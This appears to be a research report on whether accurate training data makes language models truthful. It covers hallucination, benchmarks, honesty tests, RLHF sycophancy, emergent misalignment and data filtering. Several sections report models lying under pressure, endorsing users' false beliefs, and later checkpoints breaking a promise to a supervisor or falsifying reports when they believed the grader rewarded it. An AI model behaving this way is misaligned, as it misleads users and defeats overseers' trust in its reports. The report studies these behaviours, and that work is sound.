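Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left the unknown facts out. The replication isn't fully independent, since Gekhman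 worked on both studies.

The newer study, by Kaplan and colleagues, suggests that new facts cause errors by overwriting older ones that the model stores in a similar form. They taught models invented facts about two kinds of name. After learning that "Bergadena", which sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no errors, even when the training set contained a million such facts, so a lack of storage space doesn't seem to be the problem. The result also counts against the leading suspicion in 2024, which was that a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge picks up a general habit of guessing. If that were the cause, any unfamiliar fact should do harm.

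This also suggests a remedy that leaves the facts unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised the model for moving its predictions away from the copy's. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. In a more realistic test on 15,000 examples of instructions and responses, the method reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

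### Models that know the facts and still get it wrong

Missing or overwritten knowledge doesn't explain every hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested current models on questions where a familiar association points to the wrong answer. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description rules Einstein out, but a model may still choose him because so much text links him to relativity.

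The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, followed by one fact that excludes one of them. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, to check whether the models could recall them. They tested eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, and error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Often the model gave the facts correctly when asked directly but failed to use them in the comparison.

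Another 500 questions concerned everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there, although walking is the usual advice for such a short distance. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors by frequency. In their mathematical model, a language model gives the answer with the more common association when the wording of the question does little to favor another. This is a strong assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers observed only the answers, not the computation behind them. They also designed the questions to mislead models, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The car-wash mistake might be better described as bad reasoning than as hallucination. Still,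 correcting the corpus would not help with either kind of question. Einstein did formulate special relativity and people do usually walk short distances, so a more accurate corpus would contain those associations too.

### How much current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of those it did not get right. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version of the test introduced in October 2026, put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2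 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why Astra guesses so much. How much a model knows is largely separate from what it does when it doesn't know, and the ranking of two other models depends on which of these a test rewards. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, calculated by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. That implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks higher if only right answers count, while Carbon ranks higher if each wrong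 answer loses a point, which is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a threshold of 0.5.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good. An older version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A regulator that set only a maximum hallucination rate would encourage developers to supply models that hardly answer anything.

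Two comparisons between successive models, both on older versions of the test, suggest that the differences may come from later training rather than from data. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56% and 55% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis, so their knowledge was almost the same. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower for the newer model. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A cleaner corpus would be an unlikely explanation for such a large drop in guessing with so little change in knowledge.

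But these figures can't show whether better training data goes with less guessing, mainly because they come with no measure of how accurate each model's data was. The companies may also have changed the corpus, the later training and the instructions to the model all at once. And each model's rate covers a different set of questions, because it counts only those the model failed, and a model that knows more is left with harder ones.

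The experiment with "I don't know" labels is smaller and older, but it isolates the cause better because both versions of the model had the same pretraining and saw the same questions in fine-tuning. Changing the labels on half of those questions cut wrong answers from 57 to 22 per 100.

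## Does training on true statements make a model honest?

Training on true statements can give a model more accurate beliefs, but it doesn't make the model state them. Whether it does depends mostly on later training and which answers that training rewards. Models fine-tuned on a few thousand wrong answers about health or car repair have also given criminal or malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This is the best evidence for an accuracy rule, but fine-tuning data is much smaller, and used later in training, than the data most legislators had in mind.

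### Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs

The campaign leaflet that makes the mayor of Karsholm ten years younger is dishonest only if the model has learned her real year of birth. A test of honesty therefore has to establish what the model believes as well as what it writes. Ren and colleagues built MASK for this purpose, with 1,500 examples about facts that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Each example takes three steps:

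1. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false. It might ask for a press statement that would look better with a different figure.
2. The tester asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, two related questions check that the answers fit together. A model whose answers vary counts as having no belief, so it can't have lied.
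3. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. If the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied. Comparing the belief with the true answer gives a separate score for accuracy.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1) but to be less honest (−0.60). This shows that a model can have more accurate beliefs without being more honest. It doesn't prove that scale causes lying, because the models also differed in how their developers fine-tuned them, and Ren and colleagues think such choices explain most of the differences in honesty.

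The researchers also checked whether "lying" was a fair description. They removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier replies were true. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*, reports that in 27% of the private test set, the prompt supplies the relevant fact and then encourages the model to tell the user something else. The accuracy of the training data hardly matters in these examples.

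### More honest models and one relapse

Scores have risen a lot since then. The best models on the leaderboard reach about 96%, but this counts every response that isn't a lie, including the 25% to 35% that are evasive or come from models with no clear belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% when it answered directly and 82.1% when it reasoned first. The training data was the same in both cases, so the difference of about ten points came from how the model used what it had learned.

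Developers also report large improvements from training for honesty directly. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that in 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%. A few months later, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that training the model to be honest reduced lying. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These two rates come from a revised version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, so comparing them with 71.9% overstates the progress.

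Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% for honesty and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that restates Anthropic's results. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The model more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the developer's instructions called for it. In its reasoning, it described these claims as false but the requests as "low-harm".

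This is arguably closer to acting than to lying, and xAI's revised scoring would probably excuse some of it, but a reader who sees only the finished text can't tell that somebody instructed the model to write it. In either case, the model had already learned that the claims were false, so correcting its training data would not have helped. On factual questions without pressure, Mythos 5.1 gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

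### When raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a more ordinary form of the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better answer from each pair, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

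An example with invented numbers shows how much this can amplify a slight preference. A resident of Karsholm asks for help with a card for Mayor Maren's birthday "on 14 May". The model has learned from an accurate corpus that the date is 14 March, but it initially accepts the user's date 20% of the time. Sixty percent of raters prefer an answer that accepts the date to one that corrects it, perhaps because accepting it seems friendlier. In a common version of the method, the reward model scores acceptance higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

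Training maximises this score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the strength of the penalty is β, the best solution multiplies the odds of accepting the wrong date by

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.2, the model accepts the wrong date 65% of the time instead of 20%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 raises this to 94%. A developer can get a similar result without changing the model's parameters by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. With eight answers, there is an 83% chance that at least one accepts the wrong date, in which case the user sees an answer that does so.

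*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of learning. It describes a system whose picture of human preferences is too simple to be right, and which can only estimate how much agreement matters for a good rating. If the ratings favour agreement and confident writing over correctness, sycophancy is the rational response rather than a malfunction.

The same process can also train sycophancy away. xAI tests whether its models abandon a correct answer when a user confidently states a wrong one, and reports rates of 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6. This is the company's own test of an obvious kind of sycophancy, and it probably misses subtler forms such as excessive praise. Still, rates this low suggest developers can largely remove the obvious kind if they choose to.

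### When the grader is a program

In much of today's reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, for instance by running tests on code the model has written. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what they intend and one that does whatever scores highest will behave the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed too.

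They used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method with which Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The quotation marks don't affect how the code runs, so if each copy uses the style it believes the grader rewards, the grader must influence its behaviour more than the leadership does. The researchers first tested this method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most cases.

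They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents instead set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

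In the honesty experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

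The late checkpoint was fairly honest if it believed that honesty earned a high score, and rarely honest if it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern. The evidence is limited, partly because OpenAI never released these checkpoints. Grader-following on questions of style also clearly grew in some coding evaluations, but the growth was uncertain in others. Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

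The documents in this experiment were false, but true ones might have the same effect. If a company's graders actually reward finishing the task by any means, an accurate article about them could teach a model that dishonesty is rewarded.

Later training doesn't always make models more deceptive. Anthropic took transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and finished versions of the model continue them. The finished version cheated on tasks more often, but it deceived and concealed somewhat less often. So graders can encourage one kind of dishonesty while discouraging another, just as benchmarks that reward guessing encourage hallucination.

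### Wrong advice about cars, criminal advice about money

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called "emergent misalignment". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on ordinary wrong answers has the same effect.

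Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For every question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked them 44 test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

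Training on every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on the sets of correct answers did not. The amount of misalignment was similar across fields, including maths and science, so the training answers did not have to be dangerous in themselves. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

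These scores measure malice more than honesty, but the two seem to be connected. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned open models on misaligned examples and tested them with MASK. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model contradicts its own belief by describing a product as healthy and free of problems. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but deceived and hallucinated more than before.

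A model can become misaligned even without wrong training data. This happened to o3-mini, a reasoning model, when Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote all the answers itself and received only a score for each. A rule on the accuracy of documents would not apply to such a grader.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues next mixed right and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. They warn that smaller shares could also do harm, since attackers have altered models' behaviour with far less. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold in experiments with GPT-4o. Safety and technical performance both dropped sharply when 10% of the fine-tuning data was wrong, and the models became "catastrophically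 unreliable" once less than half of the data was correct.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a contrary result. For a different purpose, it fine-tuned two smaller open models on three kinds of bad advice, but half of each training set was ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers.

| Source | Share of wrong or harmful examples | Rest of the fine-tuning data | Result |
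|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | Correct answers in the same field | No visible misalignment, but a warning sign in the model's internal state |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | 10% | Correct data | Sharp drop in safety and performance |
| Wang and colleagues | 25% (health), 75% (code) | Correct answers in the same field | Mild misalignment |
| *Activation Oracles* | 50% | Ordinary chat | Significant misalignment in one of six models |

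The studies used different models, data and graders, so the rows can't be compared directly. No one has established a safe percentage of errors, and the rest of the data set may matter as much as that percentage.

A little correct data can largely reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but the model that received it still wrote insecure code more often than the one that received secure code.

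### The character behind the answers

To find out why wrong advice has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal state before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal state into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features that had become most active in the misaligned models, then found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

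The most powerful of these features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. Its activity, the warning sign in the table, rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were wrong.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. This resembles the persona hypothesis about how models come to represent truth. A character who gives harmful advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training on them strengthens that character along with its other habits. Some of the reasoning models even produced text describing themselves as having a "bad boy persona". However, falsehood and malice depended on slightly different features.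 Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in the role of each character. If the assistant still became harmful, a simple shift towards a bad character would be enough to explain the effect.

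### Does accuracy matter most at the end of training?

Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. This is far more practical than checking a whole corpus, because a small team can read 6,000 answers, while 22 trillion tokens are too many for any team. Even a fairly loose limit on errors might help. If China's 96% pass rate applied to factual errors, it would allow 240 wrong answers in a set of 6,000, fewer than the 300 at which the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active.

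Some existing rules already cover such data. GB/T 45652 requires providers to check fine-tuning data for incorrect knowledge. Such checks add little to a model's knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining, but they apply at the stage where Wang and colleagues damaged their models. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act would apply when a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples to screen job applicants, and its standard of "to the best extent possible" is realistic for a data set of that size.

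The evidence that late training data is especially dangerous is incomplete, though. Wang and colleagues put the wrong answers only into fine-tuning, so they can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of a small, uniform data set. The format may also matter. A web page with bad medical advice shows a stranger being wrong, while a fine-tuning example shows the assistant being wrong, which should do more harm if the persona explanation is right. Real fine-tuning sets are also more varied than these. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites criticism that training on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and the weak effects in *Activation Oracles* are consistent with that criticism.

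Accurate data used late in training can also have unwanted effects. The same paper cites an experiment in which harmless but outdated names for birds caused unexpected shifts in the identity a model adopted. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title and reports a consistent change after fine-tuning in three tasks and four models. Checking this kind of data for errors would not remove any of it.

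The early corpus still matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies across questions, and that a model's internal state before the harmful fine-tuning could partly predict which questions would show it. The accuracy of the corpus also affects what a model believes, so an honest model that learned from false medical pages will sincerely repeat their claims.

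So the conclusion holds better for a model's behavior than for its knowledge. A government that wants honest models would gain more by checking the last few thousand training examples than by making the whole corpus a few points more accurate. It would also have to look at the rewards, which an accuracy rule can't easily cover because a rater's preference, such as for the answer that accepts 14 May, is neither true nor false.

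## What happens when developers filter their data for quality?

Most filters that developers run on training data don't check facts, so they can make models more capable without making them more truthful. A filter that did check facts would probably delete more true statements than false ones, because the data contains far more true ones. Developers can also keep doubtful text and label its source, although the evidence for this comes mostly from small models.

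A company that had to comply with an accuracy rule would probably start by deleting text from its training data, so research on filtering is the closest thing to an experiment with such a rule.

### What the filters look for

A quality filter removes text that looks badly written or uninformative, a toxicity filter removes abuse, and a topic filter removes a whole subject. A truth filter would remove false statements. Developers commonly filter for quality and toxicity, but rarely for truth.

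Developers usually filter for quality in three steps. First, a large language model scores a sample of web pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5. The developers then train a much smaller model, the classifier, to predict those scores, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. Finally, they run the classifier on the whole corpus and delete every page that scores below a threshold, often 3. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used such filters.

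To test how far the scores depend on style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three classifiers they tried gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. The change in style alone moved about 5% to 7% of the pages from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Such a rewrite would presumably raise the score of a page with the wrong birthday for the mayor of Karsholm as much as it would for a page with the right one.

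More detailed filters have the same gap. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) labels each document with 18 properties, including writing quality, commercial bias and how quickly the content dates, but factual accuracy isn't one of them. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages for educational value, knowledge and practical helpfulness. Some filters use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, but Idahl and colleagues point out that fluent nonsense scores well on it.

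Topic filters are designed to remove documents on certain subjects, whether or not the documents are accurate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents to keep dangerous biology out of a model. The researchers preferred deleting harmless pages to missing dangerous ones. The checks in China's standards similarly look mainly for prohibited content.

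At least one project, *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), did count errors. It used Gemini 3 Flash to record the number of incorrect factual claims in some of its documents. An AI agent then searched for the best rule for selecting training data, using features such as length and perplexity. The two best rules did not use the error count. This is weak evidence against checking facts, because only part of the corpus had error counts and the agent was optimizing for text prediction or general benchmark scores.

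### Does filtering help?

Quality filters help at the current scale of training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that they reliably improve benchmark scores, and attributes this more to removing bad text than to imitating good text.

The benefit may disappear as training runs grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions, which kept 2.1% to 50.4% of the sample. The smallest models learned more from most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, predicted cleaner text better when they had trained on the whole sample. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that training without a filter would work better only at about 10³⁰ computing operations,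 some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

These results concern prediction rather than truthfulness, and Mohri and colleagues expect coherent falsehoods to do harm. However, they think such text is fairly uncommon on the web. For textbook questions in four subjects, GPT-5 mini found an average of 2.0 to 5.9 documents that supported the right answer, and at most 0.23 that contradicted it. These figures are reassuring for astronomy and genetics, but the balance may be different for popular misconceptions.

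They also derive a condition for when a filter helps, using a simple model in which a network's answer reflects the shares of relevant text behind each answer. Let p be the share that gives the right answer. If the filter keeps a fraction k of the right text and a fraction w of the wrong text, the new share is

p / (p + (1 − p) · w/k)

The filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the false pages than of the true ones. A filter that judges style makes no difference on questions where the true and false pages are equally well written, and it does harm where the false pages are better written.

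Some developers go further and train on text written like a textbook. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that, compared with filtered web pages, synthetic text of this kind improved general knowledge and reading comprehension but lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Training on text in the form of tables gave a HellaSwag score of 7.66, compared with 9.25 for web pages. The synthetic text used less varied language, and mixing the original web pages back in restored the lost ability.

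Textbook-style data doesn't stop hallucination. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on it, yet the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes extra training data meant to reduce hallucination. That extra data includes plausible questions that nobody could answer, such as one about when an invented person crossed the Atlantic.

### Filters and factual accuracy

Few studies of filtering measure factual accuracy directly. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) did so in *Cram Less to Fit More*, where they trained a 110-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. Their filter limited how many facts the data contained and evened out how often each one appeared. The model memorised 1.3 times as many facts as one trained in the usual way, matching a model about ten times its size. The filter did not check whether the facts were true. It helped because a small model can store only a limited number of facts,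 so a larger model would presumably gain less.

The closest test of a truth filter is *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), in which researchers fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write biographies. One version used training text from Wikipedia. In the others, each model wrote its own training text, which the researchers split into single claims and filtered. One filter kept only claims that the biography subject's Wikipedia page supported. Another used a probe of the model's internal state to keep only claims that the model seemed to represent as true. The table shows the share of correct claims when the models wrote about other people.

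| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, claims the model represents as true | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Checking claims against Wikipedia raised accuracy by 14.5 to 18.3 points over keeping claims at random, which is good evidence that a truth filter can work in fine-tuning. Filtering with the probe raised accuracy even more, although the probe kept less accurate text. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that true but unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination. Some of the improvement came from writing less. The original Mistral model made 63 claims per biography, while the fine-tuned versions made 10 to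 13 and declined to write about more than a quarter of the people.

Deleting bad text can also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then steered the models, shifting each model's internal state away from toxicity as it wrote. The table compares two of the models on a toxicity test where lower scores are better.

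| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues explain this by showing that the model trained on toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can target it more precisely. However, strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the benefit of the 4chan data began to shrink above 10%. The experiment concerns abuse rather than falsehood, but something similar may be true of falsehood, since the full version of Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model needed a little false data to develop a truth signal.

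### A checker that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a company filters its whole corpus for truth. The corpus contains 300 billion checkable claims, and 2% of them are false. That would be about one claim for every 73 tokens if the corpus had 22 trillion tokens, like K2-Horizon's. An automatic checker correctly classifies 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, and the company deletes every claim the checker marks as false.

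| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 294 billion | 6 billion |
| Deleted | 14.7 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Kept | 279.3 billion | 0.3 billion |

Only 28% of the deleted claims are false. The filter removes nearly 15 billion true claims and misses 300 million false ones. Even so, the data's accuracy rises from 98% to 99.9%, so a regulator who looked only at accuracy would consider the filter a great success.

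These numbers are invented, but 95% is realistic for a good checker with an easy task. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared 880 sentences from news summaries with the original articles, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of them. Two people who independently labelled 269 of the sentences agreed with each other on 87%. Checking a web page is harder, because the checker first has to find a reliable text that contains the answer.

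A checker can also look much better in a test than it would as a filter. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) describes a collection of 60,000 claims from fact-checking articles, 90% of which are labeled "false" because fact-checkers concentrate on suspicious claims. If the company ran its checker on that collection, more than 99% of the claims it marked as false would be false, compared with 28% of those it marked as false in the corpus.

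The company could delete only the claims that the checker marks as false with high confidence. If this caught half of the false claims and removed only one true claim in 1,000, then 91% of the deletions would be correct and the company would lose about 300 million true claims instead of 15 billion. But 3 billion false claims would remain and data accuracy would reach only 99.0%, so a rule based only on data accuracy would favour the harsher filter.

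### Which facts the filter would lose

The checker would make more mistakes on some parts of the corpus than on others. A checker that looks for support in a reference text rejects true claims that the reference leaves out. In the biography experiment, the researchers had to assume that each Wikipedia page contained everything relevant about the person.

Without a reference, a language model checking facts has to rely on memory. It may do so even when told to use only the text in front of it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) warns that models fill gaps in a document with remembered facts, and that demanding accuracy encourages this unless the instructions define accuracy as faithfulness to the document. Memory may be good enough for checking claims about Einstein, but a model remembers little about Ilse Maren, the mayor of Karsholm, and may judge claims about her by how plausible they sound.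 It would then reject surprising truths and accept plausible errors such as "14 May".

People can easily miss errors of this kind too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an existing data set classed as factually consistent with their sources, and found errors in 128. If developers test a checker against labels like these, they will count some of its mistakes as correct answers.

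Rare facts are the most likely to be lost when a filter wrongly deletes pages. If 100 pages state a fact and the filter wrongly deletes 5% of them, 95 remain. If only one page states it, the fact has a 5% chance of disappearing, and probably more, since checkers know least about obscure subjects. Most subjects are obscure. In the training corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), about 3.2 million of the 4.3 million people, places and other entities with at least one linked mention have ten or fewer, and only 13,000 have more than 1,000.

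Developers can help models learn rare facts by adding text instead of deleting it. *AFCS* (2026) replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a late training stage with synthetic text built around individual facts. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on PopQA, a test of facts about entities, from 23.2% to 26.1%. In a related experiment, the method's advantage over another way of rewriting text was largest for rare and moderately popular entities.

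The false claims that a filter misses are likely to be the harmful ones. A checker trained on the web may have learned popular misconceptions from it, so it should catch scattered errors more easily than widespread ones. In the earlier example of 100 pages on the mayor's birthday, 20 correctly give 14 March, 30 repeat 14 May and 50 give various other dates. A filter that deletes the 50 scattered errors doubles the accuracy of the data to 40%, but 14 May is still the most common date. Deleting 11 copies of 14 May instead would leave the accuracy at 22% but make 14 March the most common date.

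### Marking the source instead

Developers can keep doubtful text and start each document with its web address or another marker of its source. They usually remove this information before training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) observes that without it, a model can tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of their style.

Marking useful training data can reduce the harm done by junk data. In an early experiment, reported in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies and measured how much knowledge the models stored per parameter. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, which described people whose details appeared 100 times each. The rest were junk, describing people from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for a model to learn about them. The junk reduced the knowledge stored from the useful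 biographies by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of 2, although nothing in the training explained what the token meant. When they used the token and also raised the number of appearances per person to 300, the models stored as much as they had with 100 appearances and no junk.

The junk was no less accurate than the useful text, since the researchers had invented both. It did harm because it used up the models' capacity on facts they could not retain. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people many times did no harm. Deleting the junk would have worked at least as well as marking the useful text, but only because the researchers knew exactly which biographies were useless.

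Later studies found benefits from marking real web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), adding web addresses let a 1.6-billion-parameter model reach the same average benchmark score with 33% less data. Tests with scrambled addresses suggest that the markers help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses let a model train on 40% less data, but found no noticeable gain from labelling documents with their topic or quality score. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that markers can weaken a model's ability to infer context from a short prompt.

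Those studies measured efficiency and general ability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model absorbs more from a source that has proved reliable. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, and on statements of who each alias was. Every statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always fitted the answers, while statements with the other never did.
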